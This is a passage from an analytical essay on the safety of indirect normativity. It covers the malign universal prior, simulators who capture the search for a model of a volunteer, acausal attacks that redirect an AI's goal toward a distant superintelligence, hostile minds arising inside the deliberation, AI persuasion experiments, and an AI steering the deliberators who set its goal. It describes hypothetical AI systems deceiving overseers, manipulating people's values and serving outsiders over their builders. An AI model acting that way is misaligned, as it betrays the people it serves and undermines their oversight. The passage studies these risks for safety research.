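That argument assumes that enough civilisations care about the prize. Wyeth suspects that caring about every world that mathematics can describe is a philosophical mistake. And if civilisations everywhere recognised the danger and refused to base decisions on the universal prior, nobody would gain anything by interfering with it. But anyone who writes the prior into an AI's goal restores the incentive to interfere by offering a very large prize. Xu considers a desperate humanity that uses the prior to construct a utility function that will control its entire future. He expects that function to represent the aims of some simulated world, perhaps with a share for human values if the simulators make acausal bargains.

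### Can simulators study something no computer can calculate?

No computer can calculate the universal prior, including computers inside a simulated world. In 2024 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that the simulators therefore face a dilemma. If the people they hope to influence somehow use the real prior, those people live in a world that the simulators cannot simulate. If those people use a computable substitute, they will want one that gives answers in a reasonable time, so it will favour fast programs. A program that computes billions of years of galaxies before outputting one useful bit is short but very slow, so the simulators could influence the real prior, which nobody would be using, but would have little effect on the substitute.

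The simulators would also have to simulate themselves, because checking how a predictor responds to them means simulating its world, including the predictor's own simulation of theirs. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it, because the simulation also has to compute irrelevant stars and planets. By the time the inner copy reached the moment when the predictor reads their output, that moment would be long past for the simulators.

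One reply is that rough knowledge may be enough. An expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can guess which signals officials will trust, and exploit them, without building a replica of the government. nostalgebraist answered that small inaccuracies can matter a lot. Engineers who leave out the thin layer of air next to a wing will make large errors in predicting how the wing behaves, and the errors do not vanish as the layer gets thinner.

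The dilemma has some force against predictors that people might build, but much less against Christiano's definition. His designers write a finite text that mentions the shortest program, without ever running the search for H, and a computable world can contain people who write such a text. The designers also have no practical reason to prefer fast programs, since no one has to wait for the answer. They could add a penalty on running time, but that would be a different definition. The simulators still need to judge whether their program is the shortest that fits, and they may be unable to prove it, but they may still think the chance of success justifies the effort.

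### Getting an answer out of a world

A program that computes a world must also specify which part of it to report. Xu imagines a program that computes our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could control that output by moving iron, but the rule is long, so it has little weight. Inhabitants of the Game of Life would do better to control cells near the starting pattern, because those cells have short descriptions.

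However, many of the simplest places to read may be out of reach. Most of our universe is too far away for us to affect, and a rule that reports a cell from the first moment will have printed a lot before anyone is alive to interfere. Some rules may also read so often that no machine could keep up. Xu accepts these difficulties but replies that honest programs face them too, since one particular person's keyboard is not a simple place to read either.

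Michael Cohen made a more basic criticism in 2021. Suppose a world's program has 80 instructions, each of which could print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing, and the inhabitants can observe only how their world changes. There are 3^80 possible combinations, about 1.5 × 10^38, and the inhabitants have no evidence about which is correct. If they pick one and act as though it were true, they will be right no more often than chance, however intelligent they are.

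Cohen also doubted that sensible agents would behave this way. Given a choice between a sure 0.9 and an even chance of 1 or 0, they would take the 0.9 rather than toss a coin and then act as if they knew the gamble would yield 1. In Christiano's story, the simulators act on a guess about their output and devote themselves to a project that is perhaps 1 per cent of what they care about. Each step might use up only a few bits, but when Cohen added them up, the simulators' intelligence seemed to contribute almost nothing.

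Christiano agreed about the limit but thought it did not settle the comparison. Nearly all rules for reading a world produce rubbish that no one could control and that would never match the volunteer's record. The few that produce something coherent include those that read the real record, which have to locate one camera on the early Earth or a magnetised patch on one hard drive. Simulators can make their message much easier to find. For example, they can arrange clumps of matter the size of stars, run experiments at energies that never occur naturally, and build a quadrillion cameras, all at once. He conceded that the original camera has the advantage of coming earlier in history, in a less crowded world, but thought this minor.

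Christiano's argument is the stronger one when the honest program also computes a universe. The simulators do not need to know which rule reads data out of their world; they only need to control more of the usable rules than a single camera does. A compact model of the volunteer's brain would be harder to beat, because it has natural places for what she sees and what she types. The simulators' program needs one rule for putting T's messages into their world and another for taking the replies out, and each rule adds to the program's length. Nobody has measured how long either program would be.

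### What a lead of fifty bits would do

Suppose, with invented and unrealistically small figures, that an honest model of the volunteer's brain takes 1,000 bits. A program that computes the simulators' world and reads their output takes 950. Both reproduce the whole record. Their weights are 2^−1,000 and 2^−950, so the odds in favour of the simulators are

2^−950 / 2^−1,000 = 2^50,

or about 1.1 × 10^15 to 1. Lengths of 1,000,000 and 999,950 bits would give the same odds, because only the difference counts. Doubling the length of the record would not change them either, as long as both programs continue to fit.

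A predictor that averages over programs would give the honest model less than one part in 10^15 of the influence. Christiano's definition takes only the shortest program as H, so the simulators would have complete control even if their program were just one bit shorter than the honest model.

The outer AI would not know which program is shorter, and would have to act on its best estimate. Suppose it gives 60 per cent probability to the simulators' program being H. One plan serves people, and the honest H would return 0.9 for it while the simulators would return 0.1. Another plan serves the simulators, and the two numbers are reversed. The expected values of U are

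- 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 for serving people, and
- 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58 for serving the simulators.

The AI would abandon the people who built it on a chance only slightly better than even. If there were a compromise for which either H would return 0.65, the AI would choose it, and people would keep part of their future. That would depend on the simulators accepting compromises.

### Physics, starting conditions and a pointer

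The simulators' program could be shorter even though it contains a whole civilisation. Wei Dai showed how by dividing the description of a world into parts, in a comment that Wyeth quotes. Wyeth calls the world where someone relies on the universal prior Predictoria and the world of the simulators Adversaria. If K stands for the length of the shortest description, the two programs have lengths of roughly

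K(physics) + K(starting conditions of Predictoria) + K(pointer to the observer)

and

K(physics) + K(starting conditions of Adversaria) + K(pointer to the simulation).

Wei Dai assumes for simplicity that both worlds have the same laws. Two such programs might then differ by fifty bits as follows, again with invented figures.

| Part of the program | Volunteer in Predictoria (bits) | Volunteer simulated in Adversaria (bits) |
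|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 300 | 300 |
| Starting conditions | 150 | 150 |
| Pointer | 550 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 |

The table has no row for the simulators' computers or plans, because the laws and starting conditions produce these as the world runs. For the same reason, a program that predicts correctly and later turns hostile need not be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. An instruction to change its behaviour at a certain point would make the program longer, but here the inhabitants decide when to change it, which adds nothing to the program's length.

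The simulators hope to save bits on the pointer. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which sets out a formal theory of how an agent can reason about itself as part of the physical world, calls the link between a world and an agent's observations a bridge rule, and argues that this rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. The honest pointer has to distinguish the volunteer from every other place the data could come from, including the inside of a star. Wyeth notes that simulators would simulate only places where someone makes decisions, so a pointer to their output doesn't have to specify most of this selection.

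Xu estimates the saving. Simulators can concentrate on worlds whose version of the prior, which depends on the choice of programming language, makes the simulators' own world short to describe. He guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion qualifies, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. A factor of a million is about 20 bits, a billion about 30 and a thousand about 10, so the simulators would gain between 30 and 40 bits. Xu says he is unsure of these figures, and an error of a few powers of ten could remove much of the gain.

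Wei Dai also imagined Adversaria running a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each with about the same weight as the original, so that together they far outweigh it. A commenter on Wyeth's essay denied that a trillion copies have a trillion times the weight of one. Picking out one copy among a trillion generally takes about 40 bits, and 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, so the larger number of copies and the lower weight of each roughly cancel. Copies would add much weight only if many of them were individually easy to describe. In Christiano's definition, the number of copies doesn't matter, because the search returns only one program.

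If Adversaria has different laws, its program must also describe those, and Wyeth does not know whether this takes more bits than the simpler pointer saves. He expects it could not take many more, because intelligent life spreads throughout Adversaria and makes "intelligence" a concept that takes few bits to refer to there.

The simulators might not need a separate universe. Another commenter on Wyeth's essay pointed out that Predictoria's own future could contain an Adversaria, which could reuse the old data. In the case of Christiano's definition, the researchers' descendants, or an AI in their future, could keep the volunteer's record and display it somewhere prominent, followed by their own answers. A program that computes our universe would match the record whether it read the original or the display. Both versions of the program would have the same physics and starting conditions, so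 the definition would favor the one whose reading location is easier to specify. This case is more plausible than the one with a separate universe because the simulators don't have to evolve elsewhere or reconstruct the volunteer's life from scratch.

### Would a longer record expose them?

A reviewer of Xu's essay argued that enough data must eventually defeat hostile programs. In any computable world, the universal prior's predictions provably become about as good as those of the best program. Simulators lose weight when they predict badly. Each time they give the actual next bit half the probability that the honest model gives it, they lose one bit of their lead, so fifty such deviations would use up a fifty-bit lead. A program that confidently predicts the wrong bit drops out immediately.

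Wyeth reaches a similar result by counting. Simulators want to intervene at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions, and fewer than 2^21 moments (about 2.1 million) have descriptions of 20 bits or less. As more of these pass without incident, the inhabitants of Predictoria should increasingly doubt that they live in a simulation of this kind. But two million moments is still a lot, and uncertainty about whether they are simulated could influence important decisions for many years. Wei Dai also noted that simulators could abandon each simulation soon after intervening and start a new one from the real, undisturbed history. Observers who had seen no interference would then still have to consider that it might be about to begin.

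The guarantee limits the total loss from mistakes but not when they happen. A commenter replied to the reviewer that simulators can predict honestly wherever an error would show, and deviate only at an important decision on which nobody will get feedback. They may need to lie only once to control such a decision. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who ask a predictor what conclusions a person in a sealed room will reach after thinking for a year. After the year, someone can check the prediction against what the person wrote.

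No one can observe what Christiano's volunteer would do with an infinitely powerful computer, so every use of H goes beyond the recorded data and can't be checked against her actual behavior. A longer record helps against programs that fit it by luck or crude imitation, but not against agents who deliberately reproduce it and wait until it ends to change their output.

This would be less of a problem if reproducing the record took too much computing power. Brain scans and years of responses depend on exact historical detail, and the search excludes any simulator that gets even one bit wrong. Christiano accepted in discussion that this difficulty might make the universal prior harmless when people apply it to real data. However, it would least hinder the simulators with the most computing power, and our own descendants could copy the file instead of reproducing it.

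The reviewer also expected the problem to disappear once theorists know how to describe agents that are part of the world they reason about. The commenter doubted this, because a creature that used mathematical reasoning to estimate features of the universal prior seemed to him to have much the same weakness. The outer AI is such a creature. He still thought the problem was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases.

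### Is it wrong to listen to the simulators?

Wyeth was once sceptical of the whole argument for a different reason. If the universal prior assigns a high probability to someone running our world and planning to interfere with it, perhaps that conclusion is correct. We should then take it seriously too, and adjusting our predictions would be good reasoning rather than a successful attack. A commenter on Xu's essay suggested that such a belief could be supported if the only explanation physicists found for the exact value of some constant of nature was that simulators like to run worlds with that value.

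Wyeth changed his mind because the prior makes an assumption that nobody in our position would make. It does not take for granted that its predictions are made by a machine or a brain inside the world, and it treats the data as if they might as well have come from a cloud of dust. Data from an intelligent observer are therefore improbable under the prior, but they are to be expected in a world run by beings who are interested in intelligent observers. Wyeth compares this to someone who reasons that it would be very odd to be a conscious being instead of a rock, so a conscious creator must have arranged it. We already know that anything reasoning about our universe must be able to reason, so we should not treat the fact that we are intelligent observers as such strong evidence for a creator or simulators.

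Wyeth now accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice. Adversaria must be simple, produce life early, have huge spare computing power and perhaps coordinate with other worlds like it. Predictoria must be computable, preferably simple, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria. So many conditions are a good reason for doubt, but the argument covers an enormous number of possible worlds, and a small fraction of them might be enough. Another reviewer of Xu's essay complained that nobody had tried to estimate how the number of short programs containing such simulators compares with the number containing people who rely on the prior. Without that comparison, neither Christiano's confidence nor Wyeth's doubt has much support.

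The claim that it is right to heed the simulators helps Christiano's definition even less. Suppose the volunteer does live in a simulation, and her simulators will take over her keyboard after the record ends. A program that models this takeover would then predict very well what appears on the screen. It would still be a terrible choice of H, as disastrous for the designers as if the belief about simulators were false, because they wanted her judgement rather than the best forecast of her keystrokes.

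### Would a better decision theory help?

Some people regard the whole problem as a fault in how agents make decisions. A commenter on Wyeth's essay argued that simulators simulate an agent only when they expect it to respond. If an agent's policy is to ignore simulators, they have no reason to simulate it, so the agent can conclude that they probably haven't. This reasoning resembles the updateless answer to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

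His opponent replied that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory. Hostile programs in an agent's prior do not look hostile to the agent. It just begins to believe that nearly every action open to it will end in catastrophe. Since the agent uses those beliefs to choose its actions, it can't check independently of them whether somebody is manipulating it.

Decision theory does help an agent that already knows what it values. Suppose there are 999 simulated copies of such an agent and one original, and none can tell which it is. If they all follow the simulators' wishes, each copy produces 1 unit of value, for a total of 999. If they all act as though they were outside the simulation, the original produces 1,000,000 units. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the higher total, so it ignores the simulators even though it should think it has only a one in a thousand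 chance of being the original.

This calculation starts from a known utility function, which indirect normativity does not supply. One critic imagined an AI that learns its values by watching a human. The simulators would show it a "muman", something that looks human but whose behaviour reveals the values they want the AI to adopt. Someone answered that the AI could discount every hypothesis in which it is simulated, so the original AI would learn the right values from the real human. That would work if designers could state precisely which programs count as simulations, but it is unclear how they could do this.

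The outer AI in Christiano's scheme is even less able to resist. If the simulators' program is the shortest, U is whatever number they return, so an AI that ignored them would score low on its only goal. A commenter on Xu's essay similarly suggested that an agent may be safe if it already has a utility function and uses the universal prior only to work out how its choices affect that utility, but seems vulnerable again if its utility depends on applying the prior to its experiences, for instance to learn about a human. The designers can still adopt a policy of refusal, but only by not writing the search for H in this form.

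### Redirecting a goal that refers to "the programmers"

A related attack changes what the definition refers to without changing the definition itself. Some designers have suggested that an AI should work out who its programmers are and do what they really want. The AI observes its programmers only through data such as keystrokes, so it identifies them as whoever causes the keystrokes. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how a distant superintelligence could exploit this by running so many copies of the AI that the original cannot tell whether it is one of them. If there are a million copies and the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of them or the original, it assigns a probability of about one in a million to being the original. The most likely cause of its keystrokes is then the superintelligence,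 so "what the programmers want" becomes whatever the superintelligence chooses.

The influence is acausal, since the AI changes its behaviour in response to its own prediction that such a being would run the copies. The attack works only if three conditions hold. The AI must reason about the causes of what it observes. It must expect distant superintelligences to take acausal influence into account and to care about what happens in its part of the universe. Finally, a change in its beliefs about its surroundings must be able to redirect its goal. The idea builds on Rolf Nelson's suggestion that a well-meaning AI might use simulations in this way to influence a dangerous one.

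A reviewer of Xu's essay told a story that shows why an AI might find the conclusion convincing. Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world, and their spell gives it a strong desire to help whoever summoned it. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid. It reasons that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate its position, because it is about to decide the fate of a world, whereas few would simulate a milkmaid's. It concludes that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to please them. The milkmaid, reasoning equally well, has much less reason to think she is being simulated. A person and her AI could therefore reach different conclusions about whether they are in a simulation.

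Another commenter objected that human motives do not work like this. The being would feel attached to the weeping wizard in front of it, not to an abstract summoner. If its motives conflicted, it could look for a plan that satisfied all of them or stop and ask. The reviewer answered that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything, and one that tolerated small conflicts would act on the simulation hypothesis, because that hypothesis would seem overwhelmingly probable.

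The copies would not necessarily convince every AI. A commenter on Arbital's article argued that if simulations only cause an AI to make occasional mistakes, programmers can correct them, provided that no small number of mistakes can do irreversible harm. An AI that is 99.999 per cent sure it is in a simulation might make tens of thousands of errors, but the commenter regarded this as a failure to learn. A competent AI that had predicted a hundred times that the simulators were about to reveal themselves, and been wrong each time, should stop expecting it. On this view, the AI's mistake is to count every copy as equally likely.

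A commenter in the same discussion replied that the belief may not be an error. A superintelligence would need little compute to simulate an AI that has not yet become powerful. It would prefer to make the AI expect the copies without running them, but if the AI can tell that this is a bluff, the superintelligence can run them. Nearly every AI that believes itself to be a copy will then be right. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove this one, and the original AI would share it because it has the same evidence as the copies.

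The attack on "the programmers" corrupts the AI's beliefs about what its definition refers to, whereas the attack on Christiano's search corrupts the definition itself. Telling the AI the whole truth would therefore fix only the first problem. Once the original AI knew that it was outside any simulation, it would identify the people at the keyboard as its programmers and serve them again. An outer AI that learned that H is the simulators' program would serve the simulators with more confidence, because its definition really does pick them out.

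Christiano's definition contains the volunteer's record as a fixed string of data, so U is the same number whether the AI runs in a laboratory or inside a simulation. A superintelligence could not change what U refers to by making a million copies of the AI. It would have to win the search for H. If the designers instead told the AI to use "the record on the disk in this building", simulators could put every copy in a simulated building containing a disk they control.

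## How the deliberation itself can be corrupted

Suppose no simulator wins the search and H is a faithful model of the volunteer. Christiano's definition then starts with an honest person at T's keyboard, but nobody outside can interrupt H or correct the number H returns. Anything that takes over the keyboard or changes H's mind for the worse therefore also takes over the AI.

### Hostile minds inside the computer

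The deliberators may write a hostile AI by mistake, or run something in which one develops. They have good reasons to take both risks, because they will want help with hard questions and H will want company.

A few lines of code may be enough to build a dangerous mind on T, whereas on an ordinary computer it takes a lot of skill or a lot of machinery. Suppose H writes a loop that tries every program up to 1,000 bits long, about 2 × 10^301 of them, stops each after a fixed number of steps, and keeps the one that gives the best answers to a list of moral questions. The winner may be a wise adviser, or it may be a mind with aims of its own that answers well because good answers get it chosen. Both would score full marks, so H could not tell from the answers which one the loop had found. If H looks for the shortest program that fits some data, simulators may capture that search too, since H would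 be relying on the universal prior inside T just as the designers did outside it.

Recruiting colleagues from simulated worlds carries a similar risk. The inhabitants of a world like Earth may develop powerful AI and lose control of it. If H recruits from that world afterward, the person H copies out may be controlled by the AI. The AI would only have to guess that someone might be looking for colleagues and provide an appealing candidate; it would not have to win a search for the shortest program.

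In the 2012 discussion, the critic who had feared that T itself might alter H accepted that a plain Turing machine would not. But the critic noted that the deliberators would then have to learn to build a trustworthy question-answering AI without accidentally building a hostile one first. The critic thought it reasonable to assume that they would, but said this needed proof. Another participant advised designers to keep the starting set-up simple and concentrate on safeguards for the research inside it.

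Unlike AI researchers in our world, the deliberators have no competitors to race against, and they can study a program for 10,000 years before running it. But they also have unlimited time to make a mistake. If each century carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal error, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent, and for 10,000 centuries it is about 0.005 per cent. Extra time is safe only if the risk falls fast enough as they learn. A risk that starts at 1 per cent and halves every century adds up to less than 2 per cent, however long they continue. In that case most of the danger comes at the beginning, when H is alone and knows least.

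A hostile AI may also win by changing people's minds instead of seizing the keyboard. Wei Dai observed that AIs with simple goals seem to have a substantial advantage at manipulating other people's values over AIs that serve people who have complex values and are unsure about morality. A faction in T that wanted one simple thing would know exactly what to argue for and could shield its members from doubt, while an honest faction would have to leave its members free to change their minds.

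The 2012 critic also worried that something inside T might escape if the outer AI thought about it. The outer AI predicts the deliberation by reasoning about it, and detailed reasoning about a persuasive mind may reproduce that mind's arguments. The outer AI could then fall under the mind's influence even if the deliberators never did.

### Alone with T

H may change even without running anything dangerous. One objector considered the opening task far too hard for one person. H has to create other people, organise them into a productive society and stop their values from drifting, while keeping H's own values steady throughout. Christiano expected H to create pleasant surroundings and a community, which would relieve boredom and loneliness, but people's values can drift even when they are comfortable. Friends whom H has designed and could delete may also be reluctant to tell H unwelcome truths.

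Wei Dai later described safer conditions, in which a computer model of a person would live in a familiar, supportive virtual environment with other people, where nothing too strange happened too soon and no powerful outsider could manipulate them. H could eventually live in such an environment, but would first have to build it while living in unfamiliar and unsupportive conditions.

The sceptic who compared H to a kidnapped prisoner also pointed out that if the simulation stops as soon as H answers, H and everyone H has created may think mainly about their impending deaths. Since T has no time limit, H could let them all live out their lives before returning the number, but people who are enjoying themselves may never agree that they have finished.

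H may also come to care less about hypothetical people on realising that the situation is hypothetical. This could be useful, because an H who thinks that hypothetical people don't matter has no reason to make the outer AI serve the inhabitants of T instead of real people. But the same H might cause a famine to settle a question in economics, and after centuries of treating everyone they meet as unreal, H may no longer be a good judge of how to treat real people. H may also despair, having learned that everyone they loved is permanently out of reach. Vladimir Slepnev similarly suggested that an idealised person might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. These changes are hard to call simple mistakes, because they start from a belief that is true or nearly true.

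Someone suggested in 2012 that designers could test whether such a scheme's behaviour was basically sane. With enough computing power, they might run a model of the volunteer for a month and see whether it stayed calm and sensible. This would catch a model that broke down at once but not one that drifted slowly over thousands of years, and no test on a real computer could reproduce the temptations of having unlimited computing power.

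### Judgement on unfamiliar inputs

In posts from December 2018, listed on LessWrong under *Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai argued more generally that many of the safety problems of AI probably have counterparts in people. One example comes from classifiers, programs that learn to sort inputs such as photographs into categories. A classifier may do well on pictures like those it learned from but badly when given a new kind, a change researchers call distributional shift. It may also fail on an adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered, perhaps imperceptibly, to cause a wrong answer.

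People acquired their moral reactions from a narrow range of situations. Wei Dai suspected that a person's values make sense only within a small range of possibilities and become more or less random outside it. If so, it would be a mistake to treat the random part as what the person really wants and then maximise it.

He illustrated this with a computer game in which a species of apparently sentient creatures has accidentally evolved. Most people have no firm intuitions about whether the player may switch the game off, whether it helps to save the game first, or whether saving still helps if the player never intends to resume it. The same is true if the player can't save the creatures but could recreate them exactly from a short number, or if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game on the same computer. Always leaving the game running isn't a safe answer, because it may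 waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. H would face such questions in practice, since H can create creatures like these at will and copy, pause or delete them.

The commenter cousin_it drew the opposite lesson, that reflection is dangerous and basic instincts protect against it. A gut feeling that mass killing is wrong may stop a person whose grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people. Wei Dai replied that gut feelings are reliable only in conditions like those that formed them, though he later suggested that instinct and explicit reasoning should check each other. Inside T, both may fail at once, because the situations are too strange for instinct and the arguments may be too long for anyone to check by feel.

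The parallel with classifiers has limits. Another participant pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. For example, people with brains suited to foraging have discovered quantum mechanics. But physicists can run experiments that expose bad reasoning, and the deliberators have no such check on their ethical conclusions. The success of physics is therefore only weak evidence that long moral reflection would also succeed.

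### Arguments that persuade without being right

An argument can act like an adversarial example if it exploits a flaw in human reasoning. Such arguments may be so rare that a person who reads widely might never meet one, so the danger comes from searching for them, even unintentionally.

Suppose a million arguments bear on some moral question, and ten of them are wrong but almost irresistible. Someone who reads 20 at random has about one chance in 5,000 of seeing any of those ten. If H instead asks a program to rank all million by how convincing H would find them, the ten will rank at the top. The most convincing arguments are the best ones only if H is never convinced by anything false. An honest program could do this damage just by following the request, while a hostile one would choose the conclusion first and then look for whatever would make H accept it.

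Experiments can measure how easily skilled persuasion moves ordinary people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a typed conversation with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations were limited to ten turns and lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

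The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Afterwards, 43 of them used a coaching tool in two four-hour sessions to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
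|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

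The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI's conversations contained about 37 factual claims each, and across the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. The most worrying result is that participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), so deliberators may not notice when an adviser is misleading them.

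Even so, the experiments tested quick, one-sided conversations with a stranger. The participants had no opposing AI to answer the first one and no colleagues to consult. Deliberators in T could spend a year checking each of the 37 claims. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

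Other differences make the deliberators' position worse. The AI systems in the experiments were general models following a fixed strategy, whereas a program on T could simulate H a trillion times and keep the message that worked best. It could also go on talking for centuries, so it would matter less if the effects of persuasion faded. The experiments measured only how far people's views moved, not whether they moved towards the truth, which nobody can score for most policy questions. The results count against the assumption that intelligent adults can usually detect manipulation, but they don't show whether people with unlimited time and good institutions would learn to resist it.

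### Restricting what each deliberator sees

Christiano has proposed protecting deliberators by limiting what each one sees. Many copies of a person each receive a small part of a huge question, work on it briefly, and pass on a short answer, instead of one person studying the whole question for years. If one copy reads something harmful, the damage may stay within that copy's task. Supporters rely on the observation that hardly any ordinary page of text could corrupt someone's values within an hour.

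The experiment gives this some support. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI that had to write messages of about the same length as the coached debaters' and at about the same speed. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37, and lost its lead over the debaters, but it still persuaded people about as much as they did.

A critic of the proposal replied that ordinary pages are the wrong comparison. Somebody could produce a harmful page with only a model of the reader and a fairly crude method of optimisation, without a very powerful AI. The restriction also has to allow useful work, and if the small answers can combine into reasoning as deep as a person could manage in several years, they may also combine into a bad argument that no single copy sees in full.

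The problem gets harder as the copies read more pages. If one page in a billion is harmful and the copies read a trillion pages between them, about 1,000 readings will go wrong. Having several readers take a majority vote on each page would help if their mistakes were independent, but copies of the same person are likely to fall for the same page. A varied community would do better. The scheme is still more promising inside T than in our world, where hostile outsiders can write pages. In T, nobody is trying to corrupt the deliberators unless the deliberators have created or simulated someone who wants to.

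### Telling a change of mind from corruption

All these precautions depend on the deliberators recognising corruption. They can't check whether a new opinion is correct, because the deliberation is meant to find out what is correct. They also can't treat every large change as suspicious. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that recommend drastic revisions to human values because evolution shaped those values. Evolution favours attitudes that help people survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes are true. If H reads such an argument and abandons a special concern for family, H may have escaped an ancient bias or fallen for a clever mistake, and an outside observer would have trouble telling which.

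*Legitimate Deliberation*, a LessWrong essay from November 2025, tries to judge opinions by how people reach them. It starts with a relation that it calls endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a claim X if she would adopt his probability on learning it:

P_Alice(X, given that P_Bob(X) = p) = p.

For example, suppose Alice thinks a bridge has a 30 per cent chance of surviving a flood. She endorses Bob, an engineer, about the bridge if she would adopt whatever probability she learned he gave it, such as 90 per cent.

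The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that a rational agent endorses all its own future opinions. The essay considers this unrealistic for humans. Next year, a person will know less than they do now about what they had for lunch yesterday, and nobody should defer in advance to what they will think when drunk. Similarly, after 500 years H will have learned an enormous amount, but may also have forgotten important things or entered a state as unreliable as drunkenness. Christiano's definition accepts H's final verdict even then.

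The essay warns against choosing the deliberation that people would endorse most strongly, because the option with the highest endorsement probably exploits a flaw in how people decide whom to trust. It therefore distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy, the quality of good reasoning that endorsement is meant to detect. Since endorsement is an imperfect guide to legitimacy, a designer could at least pick at random from the options that score well instead of always taking the top one.

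The essay lists dozens of signs that an argument is legitimate. It gives no simple formula and suggests that there is probably none. Some signs concern the argument itself, such as valid steps and a small number of credible assumptions. Others concern its history: nobody was aiming at a particular conclusion, critics had a chance to object, and independent lines of reasoning reached the same conclusion. The historical signs are especially useful because deliberators can check them without already knowing the right answer. An argument that a program selected for its effect on H fails this check, however convincing it sounds.

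The essay applies the idea to an AI that people continually retrain. An AI that fully endorsed whatever it would later believe would shut down today if it expected people to tell it tomorrow that it should have. That seems safe in the case of shutdown, but if the AI could manipulate people into approving of manipulation, it would also count their approval as proof that it had acted well. The remedy is for the AI to trust future feedback only to the extent that the feedback would be legitimate, which rules out any feedback it could get by deceiving people. H could similarly trust later opinions only if H came to them in acceptable ways.

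But H would need a good idea of legitimacy before starting, and in the essay's account, people and AIs would improve theirs gradually. The hope is that there is a "basin of attraction" in which approximately legitimate reasoners tend to correct their remaining errors. The essay also acknowledges that ruling out many methods of manipulation but missing a few could easily be catastrophic. The argument therefore needs a way to measure approximations so that a close enough one can't lead to disaster, and the essay doesn't provide such a measure.

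A commenter doubted that there is a single basin. People have conflicting ideas about how to settle disagreements, including disagreements within themselves, and different ideas of legitimacy may lead to different final values even if nobody makes a mistake. The commenter advised taking steps that seem legitimate at each stage and accepting that slightly different starting points would lead to different results. This is sensible advice for a society that can't avoid changing, but if several conclusions are equally legitimate, an opponent who influences small early choices can steer the deliberators towards the most convenient one without breaking a rule.

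Another commenter wanted legitimacy to govern how the parts of a system communicate. A reasoner may need to think about a hostile mind and even work out what it would argue, and it could do so as long as the results don't reach parts of the system they could harm. This rule would work for both the deliberators and the outer AI trying to predict them. But somebody still has to decide what may pass between the parts, and must either look at the dangerous material or trust a summary of it.

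One critic of indirect normativity argued that, because deliberation can be corrupted, the deliberators' conclusion should not be treated as the definition of human values. We can already describe ways people might become twisted in an ideal environment, so we must have some standard other than whatever they conclude. The critic hoped that a better understanding of values would let designers automate the check for corruption and include it in the definition. Defenders can reply that the deliberators know about the same dangers and can watch for them. This reply works as long as the deliberators are still sound, but a corrupted group could inspect itself and sincerely report that it found no problem.

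H could guard against this by saving a copy of themselves on the first day and later asking the copy to approve the community's conclusions. The copy would not have drifted, but it would also lack everything the community had learned and might reject real moral progress. The community would have to explain its reasons to the copy, and by then it would know better than anyone how to persuade H.

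## How the AI can influence the process that sets its goal

Even if the search finds the right volunteer and nothing inside T corrupts the deliberation, the outer AI still aims to get a high number from the deliberators, who have good reason to study the AI before they decide. A participant in the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal worried that an AI that takes acausal influence into account might adopt a way of behaving that leads the deliberators, once they predict it, to choose a definition of utility that is easy to maximise. The participant came to see this as a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the deliberators return.

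### Deliberators who don't look

Another participant replied that the outer AI cannot control people who don't listen to it. Researchers sometimes imagine sealing a dangerous AI in a box. Here the deliberators are in the box and should keep the AI out. The program that defines U takes no input from our world, so if the deliberators never run a copy of the outer AI, they will return the same result whatever it does. They already have to avoid running hostile programs in T, and on this view the outer AI is another such program.

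Taking no input does not give this protection by itself, because the deliberators can still simulate the AI or reason about it. The reply depends on their choosing not to find out about the AI, which is especially difficult for H. The volunteer probably knew what the brain scan was for, so H starts with some beliefs about the AI, and H must eventually learn what the number is for.

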